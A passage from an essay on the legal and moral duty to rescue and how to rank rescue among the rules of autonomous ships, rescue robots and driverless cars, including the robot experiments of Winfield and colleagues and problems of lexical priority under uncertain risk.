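Drivers have a much clearer duty. Under Canada's *Criminal Code* (1985), a driver commits an offence if she knows that her vehicle has been in an accident with a person or another vehicle, or is reckless as to whether it has, and fails to stop without a reasonable excuse. She must also give her name and address and offer assistance to anyone who is injured or seems to need it.

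California's rules are similar. A driver involved in a crash that injures someone else must stop immediately. The usual penalty for failing to do so is imprisonment (in state prison, or for up to a year in county jail), a fine of $1,000 to $10,000, or both, according to Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 20001*. Under the text on FindLaw, the driver must also assist anyone injured, which includes taking them to a doctor or hospital, or arranging transport, if treatment is clearly necessary or they ask for it.

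In a 1953 case, the Supreme Court of California held that this duty applies whether or not the driver was responsible for the crash. If she leaves and the victim's condition worsens as a result, she can be liable for the additional injury. Linden points out that most of the practical objections to a duty to rescue don't apply after a crash, because it is clear which person has the duty, and often the driver only has to phone for an ambulance or redirect traffic.

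The duty also depends on what the victim still needs. In *People v. Scheer* (1998), which Alexi quotes, a driver argued that bystanders' offers of help had ended his duty. He relied on a 1928 case in which a driver's help had been unnecessary, but the court replied that the 1928 victim had already received all the help he could have needed.

### Protecting people who help badly

A rule that holds rescuers liable for their mistakes but doesn't hold bystanders liable for doing nothing discourages rescue. In *Horsley*, judges on the Ontario Court of Appeal suggested that a volunteer with no duty to help should be liable only for leaving the victim worse off. The department store would probably still be liable under this test, because the woman lost the help that other shoppers might have given her. Linden worried that the test also protects a rescuer who makes terrible mistakes while trying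 to help someone who was going to die anyway.

Almost all American states and Canadian provinces have since passed Good Samaritan laws, which protect rescuers from some or all liability. British Columbia's law protects anyone who gives emergency aid at the scene unless they are grossly negligent, but it excludes people who are employed for that purpose or who help "with a view to gain". Doctors in Vermont asked for this protection and got it, along with a duty to rescue that applied to everyone in the state.

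### How much a rescuer must give up

Peter Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) gives the best-known argument for a moral duty to rescue. In his example, someone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning ought to wade in, even though their clothes will get muddy. Singer proposed that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. This principle could require people to keep giving until giving more would harm them about as much as it helped others. His weaker version requires people to help only if they can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant.

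*What We Owe to Each Other* (Scanlon, 1998) defends the more limited principle that it is wrong not to prevent something very bad, or relieve someone's dire plight, when doing so takes only a slight or even moderate sacrifice. Scanlon tests a moral principle by whether anyone could reasonably reject it. A drowning child has a far stronger objection to a principle that lets a passer-by walk past than the passer-by has to one that requires getting their clothes muddy to save the child.

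Small sacrifices add up, however. Travis Timmerman (2015) imagines a woman, Lisa, on her way to stop hackers who are taking $200 from her bank account every five minutes. She passes hundreds of ponds, each with a drowning child who would take five minutes to rescue. After eight hours of rescues, she would have saved 96 children and lost $19,200. Timmerman thinks it is morally permissible for her to stop at some point. Scanlon's principle can allow this, because he thought the limit on sacrifice should count what a person has already given.

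The limit on how much a rescuer must sacrifice presumably also depends on how much good the sacrifice would do. Someone who may refuse to lose a finger to save a stranger's leg might not be entitled to refuse if losing it would save a hundred lives. The limit is also higher for someone who caused the danger. A man who carelessly knocked a child into a fast river has a much weaker excuse for staying out of the water than a passer-by, who may decline to risk serious injury.

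### Why not harming usually ranks above rescuing

Foot returned to the subject in *Killing and Letting Die* (1984) with two cases involving a jeep. In the first, the driver is hurrying to save five people from the tide and cannot also rescue one person elsewhere. In the second, the driver can reach the five only by running over someone trapped on the road. Foot thought it permissible to leave one person behind to save five, but not to run someone over to save them.

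In both choices one person dies and five are saved, so the difference must lie in people's claims. The man on the road has a claim not to be run over. The five have a claim to be helped, but it does not entitle them to have someone else killed. The two duties also differ in how far a person can fulfil them, since a driver can avoid running over anyone in a city but cannot rescue everyone in it.

Most accounts do not treat this order as absolute. A rescuer may shove a stranger aside to reach a life ring, even if the shove bruises him, and may take someone's boat without permission. The robot Robbie was similarly right to knock the breath out of Gloria. Many philosophers also think killing one person is permissible if enough lives depend on it, though they disagree about how many.

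Even the first jeep trip involves some risk of hitting a pedestrian. A strict ranking that put avoiding any risk of harm above every rescue would keep the jeep parked while five people drowned, and it would keep ambulances off the road. A workable ranking must therefore allow small risks and minor injuries.

### When not everyone can be saved

Suppose a rescuer can save either one person or five others, without injuring anybody. Most people think she should save the five. John Taurek disagreed in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977). In his example, six people need a drug. David needs all of it, while each of the other five needs only a fifth.

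If David owned the drug, he could surely use it to save himself rather than the five others. Taurek argued that if David may do this, a friend who owns the drug may give it to him, and a stranger has no duty to favour the five either. He reasoned that none of the five would lose more than David would, and that their deaths do not add up to a larger loss that any single person suffers. Taurek would flip a coin to give each of the six an equal chance.

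If rescuers flip a coin to decide whether to save one person or five, three people die on average, compared with one if they always save the five. Some philosophers prefer a lottery weighted by group size, which gives the five a five-in-six chance of being saved. Under this lottery, about 1.7 people die on average.

In *Morality, Mortality* (1993), Frances Kamm developed an argument that the number of people who die matters even if we never add up their losses. Suppose Ann is on one rock and Bob is on another, and Ann's death would be just as bad as Bob's. If Carol joins Bob, the deaths of Bob and Carol would be worse than Bob's death alone, and must therefore also be worse than Ann's.

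With only Ann and Bob on the rocks, the rescuer might reasonably flip a coin. Scanlon argued that if the rescuer still flips it after Carol joins Bob, Carol can complain that her life has made no difference to the decision. He concluded that her presence should break the tie in favour of saving her and Bob. Michael Otsuka (2000) objected that Carol's claim can break the tie only in combination with Bob's, since alone it would merely tie with Ann's. If so, Scanlon was combining people's claims, which his theory was supposed to avoid.

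Kamm's argument seems the stronger of the two, but it shows only which outcome is worse. Taurek would reject its starting point, because he denied that one outcome could be worse than another without being worse for a particular person.

The disagreement matters less when a rescuer is using a public resource. Taurek discussed a coastguard captain who can evacuate only one end of an island before a volcano erupts. Taurek accepted that the captain may have a duty to save the larger group, because the islanders share a claim to the boat and might all have agreed to that policy before knowing where they would be. Kirchmair uses a similar argument from ignorance for cars.

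It is consistent to count lives without adding up lesser losses. In another of Scanlon's cases, equipment has fallen on Jones, a technician at a television station, and is giving him painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Scanlon thought that the station should rescue him at once, however many millions were watching. If the station used a weighted sum that gave each viewer's annoyance even a tiny weight, it would leave him there when the audience was large enough.

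### Free to save nobody, but not to save only one

Joe Horton (2017) describes a further difficulty in *The All or Nothing Problem*. A building is about to collapse on two children. You can do nothing, save one child by letting the building crush your arms, or save both and suffer the same injury.

It seems permissible to save neither child, because losing your arms is too much to demand. It also seems wrong to save only one, since you could save the other without further injury. Together, these judgments seem to imply that someone unwilling to save both ought to save neither, which is absurd, and the child who would have lived has every reason to object.

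Horton's solution is that the sacrifice excuses you only if you are unwilling to make it. If you would be willing to lose your arms to save one child, you can't cite your arms as a reason for not saving both, so doing nothing is also wrong. This removes the absurd advice, but it makes the duty depend on the rescuer's willingness, which may be hard for an outsider to establish.

### Writing the duty as a ranking

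No single score can reproduce the three judgements behind Horton's problem. Suppose a designer assigns 10 penalty points to each death and 20 to the rescuer's crushed arms. Doing nothing and saving both children each score 20, so either is acceptable. Saving only one child scores 30, which is correctly worse than saving both but also worse than doing nothing. If only one child were in danger, the rescue would score 20 and doing nothing would score 10, so a heroic act would be prohibited. Lowering the penalty for the arms to 10 would permit that rescue, but it would make saving both children compulsory in the original case. A strict ranking also fails, because it requires the sacrifice if preventing deaths comes first and prohibits it if protecting the arms does.

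The partial ranking of Censi and colleagues does better if it leaves deaths and the rescuer's sacrifice unranked:

| Option | Arms crushed | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | no | 2 |
| Save one child | yes | 1 |
| Save both children | yes | 0 |

Saving both children is better than saving one, because it requires the same sacrifice and prevents another death. Doing nothing is incomparable with either rescue, so it is permissible but not better than saving one child.

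The same ranking would permit someone to walk past the child drowning in Singer's pond, since getting one's clothes muddy is also a sacrifice. To prevent this, the measure of sacrifice can count anything below a threshold as zero. Wading in and walking past then score equally on sacrifice, so the number of deaths decides between them and the rescue becomes compulsory. A rule against injuring third parties would rank above both objectives, with its own threshold to allow for bruises and small risks.

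A fixed threshold is still too simple, because if it lets someone refuse to lose an arm to save two children, it also lets them refuse to save two thousand. The threshold has to rise with the number of lives at stake and fall with how much the rescuer has already sacrificed. It also has to be higher for someone who caused the danger or has a special relationship with the victim.

Some of these facts concern past events, but a planner's violation measures usually score only the next few seconds. Two drivers may have the same view of an injured cyclist and the same room to pull over, but only the one involved in the crash has a driver's duty to stop. The other driver's position changes if she pulls over to help and people behind her drive past, assuming she has called an ambulance. If she then leaves without phoning, the cyclist may be worse off than if she had never stopped.

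## Where rescue belongs in a machine's rules

A driver who pulls over for an injured cyclist can phone for an ambulance, warn the traffic behind, press on a wound and judge when it is safe to leave. An empty robotaxi can phone for help and flash its lights, but it cannot press on a wound. Before designers can rank rescue among a machine's other objectives, they need to know which acts of rescue it should attempt and who is responsible if it does nothing.

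### Who owes the duty when nobody is aboard

Laws on rescue apply to people and sometimes companies, not to machines. When a machine with nobody aboard encounters a person in danger, the duty to help could fall on its remote supervisor, the company that operates it, its manufacturer or its owner.

The remote supervisor most resembles the drivers and captains in existing law, because she can see the casualty on a screen and act. But if she looks after 20 vehicles, one may pass a crash while she is watching another, and the French offence of failing to help applies only to a witness who knows of the danger. The operating company decides how many vehicles she watches and what triggers an alert. The manufacturer decides, years earlier, whether the machine has a loudspeaker, a ladder or any way to detect that it has hit someone. A private owner asleep at home can do very little. It therefore seems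 sensible to make the manufacturer and the operating company responsible for equipment and procedures, and the supervisor responsible for decisions during the emergency.

Rescue acts differ in how much harm a mistake can do. The operator can withdraw a mistaken call for help. A machine that stops and stays may block a road, one that shields a casualty puts itself in the way of traffic, and one that carries an injured person may worsen a spinal injury.

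Shipping law has gone furthest in assigning the duty to rescue. Tsimplis, in *Designing Norms for Autonomous Ships*, argues that a master's duty to assist is a way for states to meet their own responsibility. If so, taking the master off the ship does not end the duty, and the state has to assign it to someone else. The *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, keeps a master responsible for the ship's safe operation at all times, whether he is on board or at a remote operations centre. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one is responsible at any moment, and he remains responsible even when the ship is steering itself.

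### Uncrewed ships and people in distress

*(No) Help in Sight*, Halog's legal study from the German Aerospace Center, describes two duties that Article 98 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea requires every state to impose on the masters of its ships. A master must help anyone found at sea in danger of being lost. If he learns that people are in distress, he must also go to their rescue with all possible speed, as far as can reasonably be expected. Neither duty requires him to put the ship, crew or passengers in serious danger.

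The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) has a similar rule. *SOLAS V regulations*, a guide from Britain's Royal Yachting Association, gives the text, under which a master who is able to help is "bound to proceed with all speed" on receiving information from any source that people are in distress. Nippon Foundation's *Distress messages* reproduces an older version, which excuses a master who is unable to go, or who considers going unreasonable or unnecessary in the circumstances, but requires the master to record the reason in the log. An autonomous ship could easily keep such a record, and investigators could use it to check how the ship had ranked the rescue.

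When a ship has no crew or passengers to endanger, the only remaining excuse for refusing a rescue is serious danger to the ship itself. A human rescuer may refuse to lose an arm for a stranger, but nobody aboard an empty ship can be hurt, so its rule can put a life above delay and damage to the hull. The exception for danger to the ship still makes some sense, because a sinking freighter may spill fuel or drift into other vessels.

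Some legal scholars favour a lower standard for uncrewed ships because, they argue, nobody can reasonably expect a ship without people to pull anyone out of the water. Halog replies that the duty to rescue implies a duty to prepare for it. Otherwise an owner could escape the obligation by leaving out the equipment. A designer could fit devices that let people climb aboard unaided and provide a room with food, water and basic medical supplies. The ship could then carry the survivors to shore, though Halog accepts that it could not provide trained medical care.

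This is a good argument against designing the capability out, but it doesn't show how much capability is enough. Crewed ships also have limits. In Halog's example, a master need not detour for several days if other ships are much closer, though this might change if his ship were the only one available. An uncrewed freighter could follow the same rule. Even when it cannot lift anyone, it could still help by relaying radio messages or using its hull to shelter a life raft from the wind.

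In 2024, when members of the International Maritime Organization (IMO) were debating whether autonomous ships should give only limited assistance, the International Maritime Rescue Federation argued for full rescue duties. Far from land there are few dedicated rescue vessels, so the nearest merchant ship is often the best hope. If uncrewed ships replaced crewed ones without taking on their rescue work, people in distress would have fewer ships to help them. In June 2025 the IMO's safety committee decided that uncrewed ships should be able to assist people in distress, MarineLink reported.

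The committee adopted the code in May 2026 and invited governments to apply it from 1 July. It covers cargo ships and is not mandatory. Its chapter on search and rescue requires:

- a plan for each ship that enables the master to help people in distress;
- rescue equipment that people can use safely without a crew;
- safe accommodation for anyone the ship takes aboard, until it can deliver them to a place of safety;
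- a way for them to communicate with the remote operations centre.

Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026) reports that the IMO expected to set up a working group in December 2026 to plan a trial phase. The IMO aims to adopt a mandatory code by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032.

A national authority may agree to waive the rescue chapter, depending on how a ship will operate. A waiver would not cancel the duties in the two conventions, which the code only supplements, so a ship could go to sea with a legal duty to rescue and no means of doing so. NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* raises the code's relationship to the law of the sea as a separate issue, noting that a technical committee negotiated the code.

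The code also requires the master to be on board if there are "crew or persons on board". Taken literally, this means a ship with its master ashore would break the rule as soon as it rescued someone. The rescue chapter clearly provides for survivors to talk to a remote centre, so the drafters presumably did not intend this, and the mandatory version should include an exception.

The chapter sets no standard for noticing a person in the water. A distress call gives the ship a location, but a swimmer without a radio depends on somebody seeing her. Obstacle-detection software may filter out a human head as debris too small to damage the hull. Once the ship has found her, it also has to avoid injuring her. The skipper in *Horsley v. MacLaren* brought his propellers towards the man he was trying to save, and a remote master on a freighter would have a worse view. The rescue plan therefore needs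 to rank keeping the propellers away from her above reaching her quickly.

### A robot that heads people off from a hole

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, tested a rescue rule on real e-pucks, which are small wheeled robots, in an arena of 2.2 by 1.8 metres. One robot, A (for Asimov), had to reach a goal on the far side of a square virtual "hole". Another, H, stood in for a human. H could avoid obstacles but not detect the hole, and drove straight towards it.

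Every half second, a simulator on a laptop used the robots' current positions to predict what would happen if A carried out each of its possible actions for the next ten seconds. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so it could simulate 300 seconds of movement in each half second, enough for about 30 actions. Most of the actions were moves to points on a grid around the hole and the goal.

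The researchers explain the rule with a simpler example in which the robot has four actions. They rate danger from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal), and a low-speed collision scores 4.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | The human falls |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into the human |
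| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The human falls |

If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it chooses the action least dangerous to the human, so here it goes right and bumps into her.

The rule resolves the conflict within Asimov's First Law by scoring injury and failure to rescue on one scale. If a bystander were present, the rule would need another objective. Adding up the danger to humans would let the robot run into the bystander, scored at 4, to stop someone else from falling, scored at 10. That may be acceptable for a bruise, but the same sum would also justify breaking the bystander's leg if a broken leg scored 9.

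Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) explain in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* that the robots' software scored each action with a weighted sum instead of running this rule. The sum was based on how close the action took A to the goal and to an endangered robot, and on whether it put any robot in danger. With suitable weights, the sum reproduces the ranking. Like the fictional engineers in "Runaround", the team announced a ranking but built a weighted sum, although the two seem to have agreed in this arena.

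When A was alone in the arena, it avoided the hole every time. When H was present, A left its path in every run, intercepted H and then went on to its goal. H's own obstacle avoidance turned it away when A came near, so A didn't have to push it. A frightened or distracted person might not turn away.

### Why the robot saved neither

The team then added a second proxy human, H2, and started both proxies at the same distance from the hole. Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014), Winfield's account, gives the results of 33 runs. Robot A saved one proxy in 16 runs and both in 3. In the other 14 it saved neither, although it had time to save at least one.

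Videos of the failures showed A starting towards one proxy, turning towards the other, and running out of time. It happened roughly like this:

1. The simulator predicts that H will fall, and A sets off to intercept it.
2. Half a second or so later, it predicts that H2 will fall too. It scores every action afresh, and no score reflects the fact that A has already set off towards H.
3. The two rescues score almost equally, so a small difference in position or heading can tip the balance, and A turns towards H2.
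4. The balance may tip again, and each turn uses up time that A needed to reach either of them.

Each of these choices can look reasonable by itself, because the simulation has A carrying out the chosen action for the full ten seconds, but A may abandon it after half a second. The robot evaluates two good plans, going to H and going to H2, but then switches between them, which it never evaluated as a plan.

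For example, suppose both proxies will reach the hole in eight seconds and A needs five to intercept either one. If A drives towards H for one second and then back for one, six seconds remain and it can still save one of them. If it does this again, only four seconds remain and it can't save either.

Random variation in the robots' starting positions and times helped. Sometimes the simulator detected one danger clearly before the other, and A dealt with the first before the second could interfere.

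### Commitment, switching costs and tie-breaks

The obvious remedy for the robot's indecision is to have it remember its first decision and stick to it. In slides titled *Ethics for Autonomous Robots* (2015), Winfield and colleagues called this "just as bad", because the robot could no longer change course. That seems too harsh for their own experiment, where a robot that stuck to its first choice would probably have saved at least one proxy in most runs. But outside the arena it could be disastrous, because the first person may stop at the edge unaided, or five more people may appear on the other side.

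Constant updating also helps correct prediction errors. A's simulator assumed that H would travel in a straight line, which H did not quite do, and Winfield and colleagues found that starting afresh every half second corrected the error as A approached. A remedy should therefore let the robot keep updating its predictions but make it slower to change its target.

A penalty for switching targets can keep a robot from turning back and forth between H and H2 because of noise in its estimates. Suppose the robot is heading for H, with an estimated 80% chance of reaching H in time and 82% for H2. Half a second later, noise changes these estimates to 81% and 79%. A robot that always chooses the target with the higher estimate may turn twice. If it switches only for an improvement of at least ten percentage points, it keeps heading for H, but it still turns if H stops and is no longer in danger.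 The threshold has to be larger than the usual noise and smaller than any difference that ought to change the decision.

In a strict ranking, a penalty for switching targets would almost never affect the choice if it ranked below rescue. The designer therefore has to set a tolerance on the rescue objective and favor the current target among options within that tolerance.

Winfield and colleagues left out a rule for choosing between H and H2 because they thought ethicists rather than engineers should decide it. A reader of Winfield's blog post *Towards an Ethical Robot* (2014) replied with a passage from Asimov's novel *The Robots of Dawn*, in which a robot facing two equal harms picks one at random and then sticks to it. Sticking to the choice matters most, because a robot that chose again at random every half second would dither even more.

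Even when engineers leave out a tie-break, their other rules can determine whom a robot rescues, as Dennis and colleagues found when they rebuilt the experiment as a program. Their five-by-five grid had a hole in the middle and two humans, each with a 50% chance of moving towards the hole at every step. The robot ranked human safety first and its own safety second, then chose the remaining action that brought it closest to its goal. Its first move was therefore always to the same far corner, and whenever both humans approached at once, the hole lay between the robot and the second human. The first human never fell, and the second fell with a probability of about 72%.

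The program had followed its ranking. The researchers proved that whenever the robot had identified a human in danger and had a safe path to her, she did not fall. The problem was an earlier move that looked harmless because the robot predicted the result of only one action at a time. Choosing at random among equally good squares would have spread the risk between the two humans. Looking further ahead would have been better, because the robot could have waited where it could reach both.

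### Whom a rescue robot reaches first

Robots that search collapsed buildings or crash sites face the same choice with more people, and their rules can start from medical triage. In the widely used START method, responders sort casualties by whether they can walk, how fast they are breathing, how well their blood is circulating and whether they can follow simple commands. People who need immediate treatment come first, then those who can wait, and finally those who aren't breathing even after a responder opens their airway.

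The US defence research agency DARPA launched its Triage Challenge in 2023. Teams use drones and ground robots to find casualties in simulated disasters and report signs such as heavy bleeding and difficulty breathing. Medics then use the reports to decide whom to treat. This division of labour is sensible, but the robot still has to decide whom to examine next.

Neither medical urgency nor distance alone gives the best order of rescue. Suppose a robot is delivering tourniquets to two casualties. One is two minutes away and will survive for 30 minutes without a tourniquet. The other is eight minutes away and will survive for 12. Each delivery takes five minutes, and the journey between the casualties takes ten. If the robot goes to the nearer casualty first, it reaches the other after 17 minutes, which is too late. If it goes to the farther one first, it reaches the nearer one after 23 minutes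 and saves both. A robot that scores only its next move cannot find this solution, so it should compare whole routes. If no route saves everyone, the designer faces the dispute over whether the number of people saved should count.

New readings will keep changing the order, so a triage robot also needs a penalty for switching between patients. Overestimating an injury wastes a few minutes of a medic's time, but mistaking an unconscious person for a dead one may remove her from the queue for good. A robot should therefore be free to move someone up the list, but a medic, or at least a second examination, should confirm any decision to give up on someone.

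### After the car's own crash

A driverless car can stop after a crash, and its operator can call an ambulance, but the car cannot do everything that a law like California's expects of a driver. A 2017 Georgia law treats the usual duties as met if the car stays at the scene and the car or its operator promptly gives the police the required information. In Germany, when a car enters a minimal risk condition, section 1f of the Road Traffic Act requires the technical supervisor to contact the occupants and begin any measures needed to make traffic safe. The section does not mention a cyclist lying hurt outside the car, but the supervisor presumably still has the general duty to help in an accident.

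According to Waymo's published safety reports, a car that detects a collision automatically alerts the company's operations centre, where staff deal with the police and emergency crews and can send colleagues to the scene.

The duty to someone the car may have just hit is the easiest rescue duty to rank. After any contact that might have been with a person, staying still and calling for help should come above finishing the trip, clearing the lane and pulling over. The car should move only once it has good evidence that nobody is underneath or against it. In 2023, a Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian and then dragged her while pulling over. The threshold for stopping should be low, because a false alarm usually causes a delay of a few minutes and a missed injury can be fatal. A low threshold also lets anyone strand a car by slapping its side, so a remote supervisor should be able to check the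 video and release the car, especially if someone is threatening the passengers.

### Passing somebody else's crash

Under the common law, a robotaxi may usually drive past a crash it was not involved in, but in Germany and France the duty to help could cover a supervisor who sees the crash on her screen. It is much less clear that a company knows of a danger its cameras have recorded if no employee has watched the video.

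Passengers have duties of their own. A robotaxi passenger in Essen may have to help an injured cyclist and can hardly do so if the car drives on. At a minimum, designers should let passengers stop the car when it is safe, and rank that request above arriving on time.

Automatic reports to the emergency services are easy to send, but a fleet would send many by mistake. Suppose its cars pass 10,000 people sitting or lying near the road in a day, and ten of them need help. Software that detects all ten and wrongly flags 1% of the others would produce about 100 false reports. Several cars may also report the same person. The company's staff should therefore check the images and merge duplicates before calling anyone, unless the emergency is obvious. Otherwise the fleet would keep sending police to people who are only sleeping outdoors.

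A car should need a stronger reason to stop at a crash than to report it. With no rescuer aboard, it can do little more at the scene than warn traffic, and it may get in the way of an ambulance. It should generally report the crash and drive on, but it should stop if a passenger wants to help or the casualty is exposed to traffic.

### Using the car as a shield

If a motorcyclist is lying in the road, an empty car can stop well short of him with its hazard lights on, so that any approaching vehicle that fails to stop hits the car instead. The car may be damaged, but the only people put in new danger are those in the vehicles behind, and the car can reduce that danger by stopping where they can see it from far away. If the car has passengers, it should first let them out somewhere safe or leave the shielding to another vehicle.

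Driving into the path of a moving vehicle to protect someone is much harder to justify. Ordinary duties to rescue do not clearly require it, and the German act's rule that life takes priority over property may not cover harm that another vehicle is about to cause. Manufacturers therefore have no clear instruction to build such a function, and may well be liable for injuries if they do.

The main objection is that the car will often mistake a driver who is about to brake or turn for one who is not. Suppose only 20 of every 1,000 apparent emergencies are real, an interception would prevent a death in 90% of the real ones, and each interception has a 5% chance of killing the other driver. The cars would save 18 people and kill 50. With these invented rates of rescue and harm, more than one alarm in 18 would have to be real for the function to save more people than it killed, and even then some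 of those killed would be drivers who were about to brake.

Hackers could also exploit a rule that permits deliberate contact. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) built a small humanoid robot that helped a second robot, standing in for a human, choose between two buttons. The helper pointed to the right button when the "human" headed for the wrong one. Changing one line of code made the helper take the reward for itself, and changing the same line again made it direct the "human" to the wrong button. The researchers conclude that the risk of tampering raises serious doubts about putting explicit ethical rules into driverless cars.

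That conclusion is too broad. A car must predict where pedestrians will go in order to avoid them, so an attacker could misuse those predictions even without a rescue rule. The argument is much stronger against interception. In a car that never deliberately hits anyone, a separate safety check can reject every trajectory that aims at a person or an occupied vehicle. A car allowed to cause such a collision in an emergency needs an exception to that check, and an attacker then only has to fake the emergency. Vanderelst and Winfield suggest that a robot could confirm its ethical rules with a secure server and switch them off if the confirmation fails. A car could handle its shielding rule this way, since it can drive safely without that rule, but the ban on deliberate collisions should stay in force whether or not the server replies.

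## Ranking when outcomes are uncertain

A car overtaking a cyclist will almost certainly not hit her, but its planner can't rule out a collision. The planner compares trajectories by their estimated collision risk, which may be one in ten million for pulling out now and slightly less for waiting. Two such estimates are almost never exactly equal. This is a serious problem for a strict ranking, which uses lower objectives only to break ties on higher ones, because the lower objectives would almost never affect the choice.

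### Why a strict ranking would keep the car parked

Suppose a robotaxi ranks minimizing collision risk above finishing the trip. Driving to the airport carries a small risk, while staying in the depot carries almost none. Because the risks aren't equal, finishing the trip never affects the choice, and the car never sets off. Engineers call this the "freezing robot problem". *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* concludes that driving autonomous vehicles on the road inevitably means accepting some risk of collision.

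People face the same problem. Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* starts from the view that no number of mild headaches could outweigh a death. Someone who holds this view may still drive to the pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend, despite a chance of perhaps one in ten million that the drive will kill somebody. A strict ranking of lives over headaches forbids the drive, however many headaches it would relieve.

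Treating death as infinitely bad makes things worse, because even a tiny chance of death is then infinitely bad. In Smith's example, a doctor must choose between three medicines that have a 20%, a 1% and a one in 100 million chance of killing the patient. If death is infinitely bad, all three are equally bad. Comparing expected deaths first and expected headaches second correctly leads the doctor to the safest medicine, but it still rules out the drive to the pharmacy.

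### How small a risk can a rule ignore?

*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Smith and Jackson, 2006) raised the problem for theories that prohibit some acts whatever the consequences. In its main example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot him. Nobody knows whether he is doing it on purpose. If it is always wrong to kill an innocent person, how sure of the skier's guilt must someone be before shooting him?

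Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, extends the problem to every strict ranking and considers three answers:

- Any chance of breaking the top rule counts. This prohibits almost everything, because almost every act has some chance of breaking it.
- Only certainty counts. The top rule then almost never applies, and a car could drive at a pedestrian with a 99% chance of hitting her if enough other people stood to gain.
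- The rule applies above some threshold of probability, and below it other goods can outweigh the risk.

A risk threshold, which most engineers would choose, gives inconsistent verdicts on combinations of acts. Suppose a car may not overtake if the risk of killing someone exceeds one in a million, and it overtakes two cyclists, each time with a risk of 0.9 in a million. Each manoeuvre is permissible whether or not the car performs the other, but together they carry a risk of 1.8 in a million, which exceeds the limit.

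Applying the limit to total risk doesn't work either. Huemer considers a court system that convicts people only when the chance that they are innocent is a thousandth of the permitted level. Over millions of trials, it will almost certainly punish someone innocent. Similarly, a fleet that overtakes a million times a day, with a one-in-a-billion risk each time, has a daily risk of about one in a thousand, which is a thousand times the limit. If the cars shared a daily allowance of risk, a car in the evening might have to wait behind a cyclist whom an identical car could have overtaken that morning.

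Another option is to limit the risk to each person without adding up the risks to different people. Huemer objects that this favours spreading danger over a crowd. With a limit of one in a million per person, a car could not pass one cyclist at a risk of 1.1 in a million, but it could take a route past 500 people at 0.9 in a million each. Expected deaths on that route would be about 400 times as high.

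Huemer's preferred solution is to give up strict rankings. Breaking an important rule gets a large but finite weight, and a chance of breaking it gets that weight multiplied by the probability. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, explains why this is hard to avoid. If some benefit can justify a small risk of violating a duty, it seems that a larger benefit should justify a larger risk. The solution suits a planner because expected harm is easy to add up over a trip or a fleet. But it is a weighted sum, so it has the problems with setting weights that the example of parked hatchbacks and lorries illustrates.

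Smith tries to keep the strict ranking by ignoring very small risks and ranking only what remains. But anyone can make a risk smaller by dividing it into separate outcomes. For example, suppose a rule allows people to ignore risks below one in five million, and a pile of ten million pills contains ten poisoned ones, with the rest painkillers. Someone who picks a pill at random for a friend has a one in a million risk of handing over a poisoned one, which is too high to ignore. But if each poisoned pill counts as a separate outcome, there are ten risks of one in ten million, and the rule allows the person to ignore them all.

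A planner should combine collision risk over the whole trajectory before comparing it with the limit. If it instead checks 50 moments over the next five seconds and discards any risk below the limit at each one, it could discard nearly 50 times the limit in total.

Smith's own remedy is to ask how much explanation an event would need, instead of how probable it is. A fatal crash on a short drive, with a sober driver and a recently serviced car, would need a special explanation, but randomly picking the one poisoned pill from a pile would not, however large the pile. This prevents the trick with the pills, but it seems too demanding for a car. A child running out from between parked cars needs no special explanation, so the planner could never ignore the possibility, and a strict ranking would keep the car out of most residential streets.

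### How a tolerance can produce a cycle

Designers who want to keep a strict ranking usually add a tolerance, but this can make the ranking inconsistent. For example, a car in an emergency might have three possible manoeuvres. The risks in this example are invented and much higher than in ordinary driving.

| Manoeuvre | Risk to outsiders | Risk to occupants | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0090 | 0.050 | 0.0590 |
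| B | 0.0105 | 0.030 | 0.0405 |
| C | 0.0120 | 0.010 | 0.0220 |

A is best under a strict ranking that puts outsiders first, and C is best under equal weights. If differences of up to 0.002 in the risk to outsiders count as ties, B beats A because they differ by only 0.0015 and B is safer for the occupants. C beats B for the same reason. But A beats C, because their difference of 0.003 exceeds the tolerance.

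The preferences now form a cycle, so the outcome depends on the order in which the software compares the options. If it starts with A and B and then compares the winner with C, it picks C. If it starts with B and C, it picks A, and if it starts with A and C, it picks B. Censi and colleagues proved that a planner can safely discard a beaten trajectory, but their proof doesn't apply here because their rulebook has no such tolerance.

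One repair is to keep only the options whose risk to outsiders is within 0.002 of the lowest. The lowest is 0.009, so A and B stay, C drops out, and the car chooses B. This rule can't produce a cycle, but an option that the car never takes can change the result. Suppose the planner also generates manoeuvre D, with a risk of 0.008 to outsiders and 0.060 to occupants. The cutoff falls to 0.010, which removes B. A is safer for the occupants than D, so the car chooses A. Generating D therefore raises the occupants' risk from 0.030 to 0.050.

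The other repair sorts risks into fixed bands, each 0.002 wide and starting at zero. A falls in the band from 0.008 to 0.010, and B and C fall in higher bands, so the car chooses A. Adding D would not change this. However, the boundaries are arbitrary. Risks of 0.0099 and 0.0101 are in different bands, while 0.0081 and 0.0099 count as equal. If the bands started at 0.001 instead of zero, A and B would share a band and the car would choose B.

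Halder and colleagues use bands of uneven width for violations. If each band were twice as wide as the one below it, with boundaries at 0.001, 0.002, 0.004, 0.008 and 0.016, all three manoeuvres would be in the top band and the car would choose C. So a designer can get any of the three results by choosing among reasonable-looking ways of treating small differences as ties.

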